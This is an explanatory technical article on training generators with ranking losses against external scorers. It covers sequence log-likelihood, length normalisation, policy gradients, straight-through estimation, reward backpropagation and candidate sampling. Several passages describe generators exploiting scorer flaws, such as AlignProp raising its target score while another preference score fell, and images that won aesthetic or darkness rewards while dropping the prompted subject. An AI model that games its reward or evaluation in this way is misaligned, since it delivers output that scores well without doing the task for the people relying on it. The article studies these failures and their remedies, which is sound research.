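# Aligning a Generator with an External Scorer through a Ranking Loss

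## Generators, scorers and the idea of training by rank

A generator is a model that produces outputs such as summaries, images or protein sequences. A scorer is anything outside the generator that assigns a number to one of these outputs. It may be a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, a program that runs code against tests, or a second neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Scorers are often much easier to build than good generators. A test suite, for example, only has to detect faults in an existing program.

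Training by rank uses the scorer to improve the generator. The generator produces several candidates for the same input, and the scorer gives each a number, so nobody has to mark them by hand. A training objective called a ranking loss then adjusts the generator so that the better-scored candidates become more probable relative to the worse-scored ones. The method works because a generator assigns a probability to every output it could produce, including outputs that came from another source.

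### From token probabilities to sequence log-likelihood

A language model writes from left to right, one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the input and the text so far. It selects one, appends it and repeats. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model in the example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". After "all" is appended, the model computes new probabilities, and "the" gets 0.77. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

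Multiplying hundreds of such numbers gives something vanishingly small, so practitioners add logarithms instead. For an input $x$ and an output $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the sequence log-likelihood is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. For "all the" the sum is −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. The value is never above zero, and closer to zero means more probable. Computing it does not require the generator to have written $y$: one can feed in any text and read off the probabilities.

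The sum has an awkward property. Every extra token adds another negative term, so long outputs fall behind short ones even when the generator gives each of their tokens a high probability. Take two summaries, with made-up numbers:

| | Tokens | Probability of each token | Sum of logs | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 4 | 0.5 | −2.77 | −0.69 |
| Long summary | 10 | 0.7 | −3.57 | −0.36 |

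The short summary is more likely by the sum, but the long one is more likely by the average. Length normalisation means dividing the sum by some power of the length, $|y|^{\alpha}$. An α of 0 gives the plain sum and an α of 1 gives the average. In this example, the order flips at an α of about 0.27.

The problem first drew attention in machine translation, where systems look for a probable output by beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial sentences at each step. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) describes how wider beams tend to produce shorter sentences, and gives averaging per word as a common heuristic remedy. The choice between sums and averages has a larger effect in training by rank, because it decides which candidate ranks higher before training begins. If the scorer prefers the long summary in the table, a loss built on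 sums trains the generator to reverse its ranking, whereas the ranking is already correct under averages.

Researchers have never agreed on whether to divide a sequence's log-probability by its length. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, divided it by the number of tokens. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, a method for training summarisers, left the strength of the normalisation, α, as a setting to tune. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, used the plain sum in their losses and reported that their generators no longer needed length normalisation at search time. Current work on language models is also divided. *Limite 1B* (2026), a model's technical report, uses the average because the difference between the sums for two responses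 of unequal length partly reflects length. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) normalises because the probability of a response shrinks exponentially with its length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the plain sum as more common in production and warns that normalising can make models worse at following instructions.

### What maximum-likelihood training leaves open

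Generators usually get their probabilities from maximum-likelihood training. A dataset pairs each input with a reference output, such as an article with a summary that an editor wrote. Training raises the log-likelihood of the reference, which amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{MLE}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y^{*}_t \mid x, y^{*}_{<t}),$$

with $y^{*}$ as the reference. At each position the generator receives the true beginning of the reference, and the loss is larger the less probability it gives to the true next token.

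That formula includes only one output, the reference. Suppose the generator gives the reference a probability of 0.2, which would be high. The other 0.8 is spread over all other possible outputs, and the loss is the same whether most of it goes to a decent paraphrase or to a false statement. Even perfect training would not rank the paraphrase above the false statement because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a generator with zero loss would give zero probability to everything except the reference.

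If each input had many references, good phrasings would appear more often than bad ones, and the generator could learn from the frequencies which to prefer. Zhao and colleagues observe that most datasets have only one reference per input. Any ordering among imperfect outputs must then come from generalising what the generator learned from other inputs. Exposure bias is a further problem. During training the generator continues correct beginnings, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake leaves it continuing text of a kind it never saw in training.

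The ordering that generalisation provides is poor, at least for the summariser that Liu and colleagues examined in 2022, whose likelihoods often did not match the measured quality of its own candidates. Newer models have a version of the same weakness. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) measured how sequence probability relates to correctness in Qwen and Olmo models, on six benchmarks covering mathematics, code, medicine and other subjects. Across different questions, answers with higher probability were usually more often correct. The clearest exception was a test of instruction-following, where models without post-training showed the reverse. Among repeated answers to the *same* question, the relationship was often weak and had no consistent direction.

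Only the second comparison matters for training by rank, because candidates always share an input. The study used models of at most about eight billion parameters, and the relationship was stronger on questions that a model mostly answered correctly, so it may well be stronger in the largest models of 2026. However, several of the models had been post-trained, and this had not produced a reliable ordering.

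### The method in four steps

Training by rank supplies the missing comparison directly.

1. Draw candidates: for one input, produce several different outputs, usually with the generator itself.
2. Score them: pass each candidate to the scorer and record the number.
3. Sort them from the best score to the worst.
4. Train: change the generator's parameters so that its likelihoods follow that order, then go on to the next input.

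Suppose an article reports that a town council will close a bridge for six months of repairs, starting in March. The generator writes three summaries:

- A: The council will close the bridge from March for six months of repairs.
- B: The council has discussed the bridge.
- C: The council will demolish the bridge in March.

Before training, the generator gives B the highest likelihood, then C, then A. The scorer, say a program that checks statements against the article, gives A 0.9, B 0.6 and C 0.1, so the correct order is A, B, C. The generator has two of the three pairs in the wrong order because it ranks A below both B and C. The training step raises A's likelihood relative to the other two. The generator uses the same parameters for every article, so a little of this change carries over to other articles. Over thousands of articles, the likelihood of accurate, specific summaries tends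 to rise relative to that of vague ones.

The training procedure includes no reason why A is better. If the scorer had swapped the scores of B and C, the generator would have been trained in the same way to rank the false summary above the vague one.

A real example of the same mechanism comes from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with summaries. Liu and colleagues found that 331 of 11,490 reference summaries contained the phrase "click here", left over from a web link. BART, a summariser trained by maximum likelihood, had learned the phrase and wrote it in 96 of its own summaries. After training by rank, the phrase disappeared from the output. They think the likely reason is that candidates containing the phrase rarely scored well, so training lowered their probability. Maximum likelihood could not do this because it treats whatever is in the reference as correct.

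Such methods are often described as working "without human-labelled supervision", which is true only in the sense that nobody labels this generator's candidates. People may still have shaped the scorer, for instance by writing the summaries it uses for comparison or by stating the preferences it was trained to predict. The method removes the need to label each new batch of candidates. When the generator's outputs change, the scorer can grade the new ones too, using computation instead of annotators' time.

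### Where the idea came from

Training by rank is older than neural text generation. *Tuning as Ranking* (Hopkins and May, 2011) applied it to statistical translation systems, which scored each candidate translation by a weighted sum of features. "Tuning" meant choosing the weights so that the system's scores agreed with an outside scorer, usually BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The standard method, MERT, considered only the system's top-scoring candidate. Hopkins and May instead proposed choosing weights that put pairs of candidates in the same order as the outside scorer did.

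A small example of theirs makes the difference visible. For the French sentence "je ne vais pas" there are three candidates:

| Candidate | Outside scorer | System's own score |
|---|---|---|
| I do not go | 0.34 | 7 |
| we do not go | 0.18 | −7 |
| I go not | 0.15 | 3 |

The top candidate is the same in both columns, so MERT has nothing to correct here. A pairwise method still has an error to correct, because the system wrongly ranks "I go not" above "we do not go". To learn from such pairs, Hopkins and May subtracted one candidate's features from the other's, labelled the difference by which candidate had scored better, and trained an ordinary classifier on the results. A sentence can have thousands of candidates, so they sampled 5,000 pairs per sentence, discarded pairs whose two scores differed by less than 0.05, and kept the 50 with the largest differences.

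In an artificial test with known correct weights, the method recovered them almost perfectly with 10 to 1,000 features, while MERT deteriorated quickly as the number of features grew. On real translation from Urdu, Arabic and Chinese into English, its quality was about level with existing methods. Its advantage was that it was simple and could handle thousands of features.

Edunov and colleagues adapted this family of losses to neural networks by replacing the weighted sum with a sequence likelihood. They generally used 16 candidates per sentence. On a German-English translation task, the best training on single tokens reached 32.23 BLEU. The losses that compared whole candidates all did slightly better, scoring between 32.55 and 32.84. Several of these losses compared the other candidates only with the best one, so they did not specify an order among the rest.

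Summarisation research closed that gap in 2022. Liu and colleagues trained on the ranking of the entire candidate set. Zhao and colleagues made ranking a separate stage after pretraining and fine-tuning, and also applied it to question answering and other tasks. All of these experiments used models far smaller than those of 2026.

Preference optimisation of language models later adopted the same comparison. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the generator to raise the probability of a preferred response relative to a dispreferred one, measuring both against a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the generator from before this training. DPO is training by rank in the sense described here if a scorer chooses the preferred response, and ordinary human supervision if people do. The output does not have to be prose. *ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2026), for example,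 trains a recommender system's generator to order whole lists of items as a reward model does.

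## Why the scorer is treated as non-differentiable

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. An algorithm called backpropagation computes a derivative for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation finds the derivatives by starting at the loss and going back through each operation that produced it, multiplying derivatives along the way.

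Training with a ranking loss treats the scorer as a black box, using the scores it returns without differentiating through it. The more direct way to raise the score would be to use its negative as the loss and backpropagate through the scorer into the generator. With text, avoiding this is partly a necessity, because choosing discrete tokens breaks the chain of derivatives. Many scorers are also not differentiable. Even when a scorer is, following its gradient can lead to outputs that score well without being good.

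### Where the chain breaks

For example, a generator might have a single parameter θ and complete "The council will … the bridge" with either "close" or "demolish". It gives "close" the probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and writes whichever word is more probable. The scorer gives 0.9 to "close" and 0.1 to "demolish".

| θ | Probability of "close" | Word written | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.40 | demolish | 0.1 |
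| −0.3 | 0.43 | demolish | 0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.48 | demolish | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | close | 0.9 |

Raising θ from −0.4 to −0.3 moves it in the right direction, but the word and its score stay the same. The derivative of the score is zero everywhere except at θ = 0, where the score jumps and has no derivative. Gradient descent starting at −0.4 would therefore never change θ. Drawing the word at random does not help either, because for almost any draw, a small enough change in θ leaves the word unchanged.

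The toy example works the same way if the scorer is a neural network. A reward model for text first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token, as Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) explain in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*. The score has a derivative with respect to those vectors, but the generator's probabilities affect the vectors only through the choice of a token, which is not differentiable.

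Images do not have this problem because pixel values vary continuously, but an image scorer may still be a program, such as one for JPEG compressibility, which rewards images that compress to small files. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, a method for steering image generators, point out that JPEG rounds its numbers, so the file size has the same flat steps and sudden jumps as the toy. A test suite that counts passed tests is similar. A language model behind a commercial service may be differentiable on its owner's computers, but customers receive only its answers.

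Even when a scorer's gradient is available, developers may choose not to use it. Researchers have known for over a decade that a change too small to see can make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Following the classifier's gradient is a standard way to find inputs altered this way, called adversarial examples. Raising a reward model's score by following its gradient is much the same computation, so it may find similar flaws.

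### Learning from the scores alone

In the toy, the score of the written word is a step function of θ, but the *average* score over random draws is smooth. It equals 0.9 times the probability of "close" plus 0.1 times the probability of "demolish". The policy gradient, the basic tool of reinforcement learning, uses this fact. Write the average score for an input $x$ as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[s(y)] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y).$$

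The scores do not depend on θ, so differentiating affects only the probabilities:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y s(y)\, \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This sum covers every possible output, which makes it impossible to compute. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, and substituting it turns the sum back into an average:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

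One can estimate an average by sampling. The generator produces an output, the scorer $s$ returns a number, and training multiplies that number by the gradient of the output's log-likelihood, without using any derivative of $s$.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy. At θ = −0.4, the true gradient in the toy example is 0.19, while a single sample gives either 0.54 (for "close") or −0.04 (for "demolish"). Adding 10 to both scores changes neither which word is better nor the true gradient, but the two possible estimates become 6.53 and −4.05. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score, removes most of this noise without changing the expected result.

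Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gets its baseline from several candidates for the same input. It replaces each score with

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s) + \varepsilon},$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, applied it to NLLB-200, a translation model, in versions with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Their score was the mean of two neural scorers that need no reference translation, LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi. Training used about 1,000 English sentences for each of 13 target languages and ran on a single 24-gigabyte GPU. All 13 languages improved on chrF++, a measure of overlap with human translations, by amounts from about 0.1 points for Arabic to 5.03 for Traditional Chinese. As chrF++ was not part of the training score, the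 gains are not merely a better fit to the two scorers. Both scorers are neural networks, yet their numbers were enough.

Minimum risk training works with a fixed set of candidates instead of an average over all outputs. It rescales the generator's probabilities so that they sum to one within the candidate set $C$, and then minimises the negative expected score:

$$L_{\text{MRT}} = -\sum_{y \in C} Q(y)\, s(y), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in C} p_\theta(y' \mid x)}.$$

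Some versions first raise the probabilities to a power, which makes $Q$ flatter or more peaked. The gradient pushes each candidate's log-likelihood by $Q(y)\,(s(y) - \bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the expected score within the set. In the bridge example from the previous section, the three summaries scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Suppose their rescaled probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which makes $\bar{s}$ 0.51. The pushes are then 0.078 for the accurate summary, 0.045 for the vague one and −0.123 for the false one. The vague summary is pushed up at first because it scores above average, and is pushed down once the average passes 0.6. This method provides a baseline automatically, but the loss ignores every output outside the set, so its gradient is a biased estimate of $\nabla J$.

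Zeroth-order methods do without backpropagation altogether. They add a small random vector $rz$ to the parameters, observe whether the result improves, and infer a direction:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{J(\theta + rz) - J(\theta - rz)}{2r}\, z.$$

Estimating the gradient by randomly changing the generator's parameters and comparing scores requires no access to the internal computations of the scorer or the generator. But the generator has millions of parameters, and a random direction in a space that large is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so each trial provides very little information.

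*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) gives an idea of how much computation a zeroth-order method needs. Its method, ComPO, perturbs only the generator's output layer, with 1,600 to 1,800 random perturbations per training step. For each perturbation, it records one bit indicating whether the preferred responses became more likely *and* the dispreferred ones less likely. It then uses these bits to combine the perturbations into one update. The runs took 100 steps on 30 GPUs. ComPO was applied after ordinary preference training, and the baseline here is a model that had received only DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 32.59% to 35.79%. Mistral-7B-Instruct also improved on AlpacaEval 2, but its score on another test, Arena-Hard, fell from 14.4% to 10.5%.

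ComPO uses existing preference pairs and the model's own likelihoods, which are differentiable. Chen and colleagues avoided the gradient because ordinary preference losses can have harmful side effects on pairs with similar likelihoods. Using an outside scorer in the same way would probably take much more computation, since every perturbed model would have to generate new outputs for scoring.

### Making text continuous

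Another way to restore the chain of derivatives is to give the neural scorer an average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by the generator's probabilities, instead of the embedding of one chosen token. In the toy example, this would be 0.4 times the vector for "close" plus 0.6 times the vector for "demolish". The average changes smoothly with θ, so derivatives can pass through it, but it doesn't correspond to any word. Tejaswi and colleagues point out that reward models train only on embeddings of real tokens, and that their feedback becomes less reliable as the average moves away from any of them.

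The straight-through estimator feeds in a real token but differentiates as if it had fed in the average:

$$\tilde{e} = e_{\text{token}} + e_{\text{average}} - \text{sg}(e_{\text{average}}).$$

Here sg ("stop gradient") means that backpropagation treats the term as a constant. In the forward pass the two averages cancel, so the scorer receives a genuine embedding. In the backward pass only the middle term has a derivative, and the scorer's gradient reaches the generator's probabilities through it.

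That gradient has two flaws, which Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026) analyse in *RE3RANK*, a system for ranking search results. The gradient predicts the effect of a different token by linear extrapolation from the chosen token's embedding, which is accurate only for tokens with nearby embeddings. It also holds the rest of the text fixed, although a different early token would have changed what followed. The estimator therefore has low variance but is biased, and following it does not guarantee better text.

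The Gumbel-softmax relaxation adds random noise $g_k$ to the log-probability of each token $k$ and then computes

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

With noise from the Gumbel distribution, the token with the largest weight is an exact random sample from the generator. The temperature τ sets how far the weights concentrate on that token. A higher τ gives steadier gradients, but the scorer again receives a blend of words, which introduces bias. Lowering τ reduces the bias but makes the gradients more erratic, and the bias disappears only as τ approaches zero, where the gradients become useless.

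Tejaswi and colleagues reduced the error by mixing the average and the real embedding, relying more on the real one at positions where the generator was uncertain. Their generators were diffusion language models of about seven billion parameters, which fill in masked tokens over several passes. They used reward gradients to steer the text as the model generated it, then trained the model on the results, and report a 70% relative improvement over diffu-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses only scores.

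The results of Yan and colleagues are less encouraging for the gradient. In their system a generator writes notes on a question and 50 passages, and a second network uses the notes to rank the passages. They measured how many of the relevant passages reached the top three, averaged over nine test sets:

| Training | Relevant passages in the top three |
|---|---|
| None | 71.73% |
| Ranking network only | 76.35% |
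| Ranking network, then generator by PPO | 76.38% |
| Ranking network, then generator by GRPO | 76.31% |
| Both together, straight-through | 76.70% |

PPO is an older algorithm related to GRPO that trains an additional network to supply the baseline. Neither algorithm produced a noticeable gain, but straight-through training gained only 0.35 points over training the ranking network alone. The comparison was also uneven, because the ranking network was frozen during reinforcement learning, whereas straight-through training let both networks adapt to each other. Reinforcement learning also had little to learn from on the full set of prompts, where all eight samples received the same score in 73% of the groups, so Yan and colleagues had to restrict it to harder prompts.

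### Backpropagation through image generators

A diffusion model for images starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image is left. Each step is continuous, so if the scorer is a neural network, gradients can pass from the score back through the pixels and the denoising steps to the generator's parameters. DRaFT and AlignProp, both from 2023, train image generators this way. Storing the intermediate results of 50 denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so implementations often differentiate through only part of the process, such as the last K steps in the variant DRaFT-K.

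Reward backpropagation usually trains image generators faster than reinforcement learning does. A score is one number per image, while its gradient has a value for each of the 786,432 numbers in a 512 by 512 pixel colour image. In their survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) name avoiding high-variance estimators as the advantage of reward backpropagation. Tejaswi and colleagues likewise say that methods using only scores are often slow or wasteful of samples.

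But the extra information includes the scorer's mistakes. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, trace the failures of reward backpropagation to places where the score is "sharp", meaning that a tiny change in the image alters it greatly. They measure sharpness as the largest drop in score within a small distance ρ of an image:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x + \epsilon)\Big].$$

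In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained with DRaFT-K on HPSv2, a reward model of people's preferences between images. As sharpness rose during training, the scores from two other preference models tended to fall. Their correlations with sharpness were −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward. This fits the adversarial explanation but cannot establish it, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate.

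Their remedy is a better test, since it changes the sharpness directly. Before computing the gradient, it shifts the image slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and it perturbs the generator's parameters in the same spirit. A gain that exists only at one exact point then has less influence. For AlignProp on the HPSv2 test prompts, the scores were as follows:

| | HPSv2.1 (training target) | PickScore | ImageReward |
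|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with the remedy | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Without the remedy, AlignProp raised its target score, HPSv2, while PickScore fell, which is the expected sign of exploitation. The case was mild, since ImageReward also rose. With the remedy, HPSv2 rose by a further seven points, which would be unlikely if the only problem had been that AlignProp exploited HPSv2 too well. Sharp gradients seem to have been a poor guide even to the score they came from. However, Kim and Sim did not tune the settings of the original methods, so some of the gain may reflect a weak starting point. For ReFL, a stronger method of the same family, the target score rose only from 34.95 to 35.81. The human evidence is also limited, with 17 raters.

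Zhai and colleagues describe plainer failures in direct noise optimisation, which leaves the generator's parameters unchanged and uses the reward gradient to adjust the noise from which an image starts. When the prompt asked for a fly and the reward was an aesthetic score, the method produced a high-scoring image without a fly. When the reward was darkness, it produced an almost black image without the white cat from the prompt. Their explanation is that the gradient pushes towards images unlike any in the reward model's training data, and that its scores for such images are unreliable.

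For a black-box image scorer, one can also train a neural network to predict the scores and backpropagate through this surrogate instead. This adds another source of error, because the surrogate is accurate only near the outputs it was trained on, and the generator soon moves away from them. The surrogate therefore has to be retrained repeatedly on new scores from the real scorer. For text, a surrogate does not solve the problem of discrete tokens.

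### What a ranking loss does instead

A ranking loss needs none of these repairs. Once the generator has written its candidates, training treats them as fixed text. For a better candidate $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, the loss is some decreasing function ℓ of the gap between their log-likelihoods:

$$L = \ell(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x).$$

Its gradient is

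$$\nabla L = \ell'(\Delta)\,\big(\nabla \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big).$$

The score only determines which candidate gets the plus sign. Every derivative goes through the generator's log-likelihoods, which are differentiable whether or not the scorer is. In the toy example, the log-likelihood gap between "close" and "demolish" is exactly θ, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, including at θ = −0.4, where the derivative of the score was zero.

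The ranking loss is close to the policy gradient, which also multiplies gradients of log-likelihoods by numbers. With only two candidates, GRPO gives them equal and opposite weights however far apart their scores are (ignoring ε), so its initial update has the same direction as that of a pairwise ranking loss. But the policy gradient optimises the average score, whereas a basic ranking loss trains the generator only to put candidates in the right order, so multiplying every score by ten would leave its gradient unchanged. A generator that orders its candidates well is not guaranteed to have the highest possible average score.

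| Method | Needed from the scorer | Variance | Bias, relative to the gradient of the average score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Numbers | High | None in the plain form | Many fresh samples |
| Minimum risk training | Numbers | Moderate | Ignores outputs outside the set | Several candidates per input |
| Zeroth-order | Numbers or comparisons | Very high | Small | Very many perturbed runs |
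| Straight-through, Gumbel-softmax | Gradient and compatible tokens | Low to moderate | Substantial | Backward pass through the scorer |
| Reward backpropagation | Gradient | Low | None, unless shortened | Memory |
| Learned surrogate | Numbers, to train it | Low | The surrogate's errors | A second network to maintain |
| Ranking loss | An order | Low for fixed candidates | Has a different objective | Several candidates per input |

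Liu and colleagues chose a ranking loss partly because they considered reinforcement learning and minimum risk training less stable, and reinforcement learning more sensitive to details such as reward design. Their experiments do not isolate this advantage. Their summariser scored 47.78 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary, while GOLD, which uses reinforcement learning, scored 45.40. But GOLD learns from reference summaries rather than scored candidates, so the two differ in more than the training algorithm.

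The same approach works outside text. For JPEG compressibility, Zhai and colleagues developed MIRA-DPO, which adjusts the starting noise of individual images without training the generator. It uses pairs of images, a "winner" and a "loser", instead of a gradient from the scorer. Because diffusion models do not give exact log-likelihoods for images, the method uses an approximation. In the two examples shown, a blue pig and a yellow rabbit, the files became smaller and the animals remained recognisable, but two examples are weak evidence that the method is reliable.

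Given the same task, direct noise optimisation shrank the file by producing a nearly blank image. JPEG size has no usable gradient, so a scorer can be exploited even without one. With a ranking loss, however, training cannot calculate how to change an output to exploit the scorer's flaws, so an output that exploits one must appear among the candidates before training can make it more likely.

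## Where candidates and scores come from when nobody labels them

What a generator learns from training by rank depends on how varied and plausible its candidates are, and on how reliable their scores are.

### Drawing the candidates

The generator usually produces its own candidates, and how much they differ depends on the decoding method. Suppose the generator gives "close" a probability of 0.5 after "The council will", "shut" 0.3 and "demolish" 0.2.

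Beam search with a width of two keeps "close" and "shut", extends both with every possible next word, keeps the two most probable results and repeats. Its candidates are all probable but often nearly identical, such as "close the bridge in March" and "close the bridge from March".

Diverse beam search splits the beam into groups that choose in turn. It subtracts a penalty from a word's log-probability for each earlier group that picked the word at the same position. With a penalty of 1 and three groups of one beam each, the first group picks "close". For the second group, "close" drops from −0.69 to −1.69, so the group picks "shut" at −1.20. For the third, "close" and "shut" are both penalized, and "demolish" scores slightly higher than either at −1.61. The set now includes a false statement that the scorer can rate low.

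Nucleus sampling draws words at random from the smallest group whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. Here, "demolish" can appear with a total of 0.9 but not with 0.8.

The candidates need to differ enough for the scorer to distinguish them, but they also need to be text the generator might plausibly write. Lowering the probability of nonsense that it would never have written doesn't change its output.

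Zhao and colleagues compared the three decoding methods on four summarisation datasets, using a generator of about 500 million parameters. Relative to the same generator before ranking training, average ROUGE rose by 3.70% with candidates from beam search, 3.51% with nucleus sampling and 3.26% with diverse beam search. These differences are small, and the best method varied by dataset. The comparison also slightly favoured beam search because the final summaries were generated with it, and Zhao and colleagues found that quality was a little higher when training and final use shared a decoding method.

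Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, directly varied the make-up of the set. Two summarisers generated 20 candidates for each clinical, chemical or biomedical document, and training used only four of them, the most that fitted in GPU memory. The table gives one summariser's average gain, in standard deviations of a measure that combines ROUGE with BERTScore. BERTScore compares words by their vectors instead of their spelling.

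| How the four candidates were chosen | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.128 |
| Most varied | 0.114 |
| At random | 0.110 |
| Widest score gaps | 0.110 |
| Least varied | 0.082 |
| Narrowest score gaps | 0.067 |
| Least probable | 0.062 |

Implausible candidates did worst. Random choice did nearly as well as the best strategies, so it seems easier to make a set worse than a random one than to make it better. The whole advantage of varied sets came from the chemistry papers, so the evidence for variety is weaker than the averages suggest. Adams and colleagues claim only trends because the properties overlap. For example, the most probable candidates also tended to have better scores.

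Surprisingly, training in their clinical experiments tended to work better when the generator's ranking already agreed fairly well with the scorer's. They suggest that large corrections may push the generator too far from what it learned by maximum likelihood.

### Fixed and fresh candidates

Zhao and colleagues drew their candidates once, before ranking training began. This offline approach takes less compute, but the candidates gradually stop resembling the generator's current output. On-policy training draws new candidates from the current generator, and each new set must be generated and scored. A compromise is to draw a new set after each round of training.

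Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analysed how the source of candidates affects DPO. If the probability of each output could move independently, one small training step would change the log-likelihood of an output $y$ roughly in proportion to

$$q(y \mid x)\,\big(W(y) - W_\theta(y)\big).$$

Here $q$ is how often $y$ appears among the candidates, $W$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and $W_\theta$ is the share that the generator's current likelihoods imply. If an output wins 90% of its comparisons when the likelihoods imply 60%, training raises its likelihood. An excellent output that never appears has a $q$ of zero, so training doesn't directly raise its likelihood. Its likelihood may still rise indirectly, because outputs share the generator's parameters. After a training step on a single pair,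 Kim and colleagues saw the probability of a response similar to the winner also rise.

This is a reason to include better candidates and to refresh them. To test the idea, Kim and colleagues trained three versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The first learned from an existing preference dataset. For the second, they replaced the preferred responses with the best of several samples from the starting model, as graded by a reward model. The third continued training from the second, using the second model's own samples. The second version beat the first in 52.7% of comparisons and the third beat the second in 52.1%, both close to even, while the third beat the first in 58.6%. The third version also had an extra round of training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of fresh candidates.

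### Scorers that compare with a reference

The oldest scorers measure how closely a candidate matches a reference output. ROUGE-1 combines the share of the candidate's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate. If the reference is "The council will close the bridge in March", the false summary "The council will demolish the bridge in March" shares seven of its eight words and scores 0.88. The correct summary "From March, the crossing will be shut" shares only three words and scores 0.40.

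Adams and colleagues encountered the same problem with real documents. They made false summaries by swapping or replacing terms in the reference summaries, and correct ones by having GPT-3 paraphrase the references. On measures of relevance to the reference, the false summaries averaged between 0.94 and 0.97 across the three datasets, while the paraphrases averaged between 0.90 and 0.94.

A generator trained on such scores can still improve, though not necessarily in accuracy. Chemists compared generated abstracts of 25 papers and, on average, ranked those written after the generator was trained for relevance above those written before. But they marked 3.10 factual errors per abstract after this training, hardly fewer than the 3.24 before it.

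Zhao and colleagues replaced word overlap with similarity in the generator's own hidden states, the vectors that it computes for each token in context. Their scorer takes each span of $n$ tokens in the candidate and finds the most similar span in the reference:

$$P_n = \frac{1}{|\hat{e}|}\sum_i \max_j\; \hat{e}_{i:i+n}^{\top}\,\bar{e}_{j:j+n},$$

where $\hat{e}$ holds the candidate's vectors and $\bar{e}$ the reference's. A second quantity, $R_n$, does the same from the reference's side, and $F_n = 2P_nR_n/(P_n+R_n)$ combines them. The score is the sum of $F_n$ for spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens. It needs no second model, and because the vectors depend on the input, the same words can score differently for different articles.

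With this scorer, average ROUGE rose by 3.20%, compared with 3.26% when ROUGE itself was the scorer. That is a strong result for the hidden states, since the other generator was trained on the same measure used in the test. When Zhao and colleagues removed the context by using each token's plain embedding instead, the gain fell to 1.64%, and on one dataset, XSum, the generator ended up slightly worse than before training.

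### Rerankers and language models as scorers

Reference outputs are often unavailable. Search queries are an example: a system that answers questions from web pages may first rewrite the user's question, and nobody has a list of ideal rewrites. Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *RaFe*, graded rewrites with a public reranker, a network that estimates how relevant a document is to a query. They ran a search with the rewrite $q'$, collected the documents $D'$ and averaged their relevance to the *original* question $q$:

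$$S(q, q') = \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{d \in D'} M(q, d),$$

with $M$ as the reranker. Rewrites that scored above the average of the whole training set counted as good and the rest as bad. Such a threshold is crude for making pairs, because all rewrites of an easy question may land on the good side and all rewrites of a hard one on the bad side.

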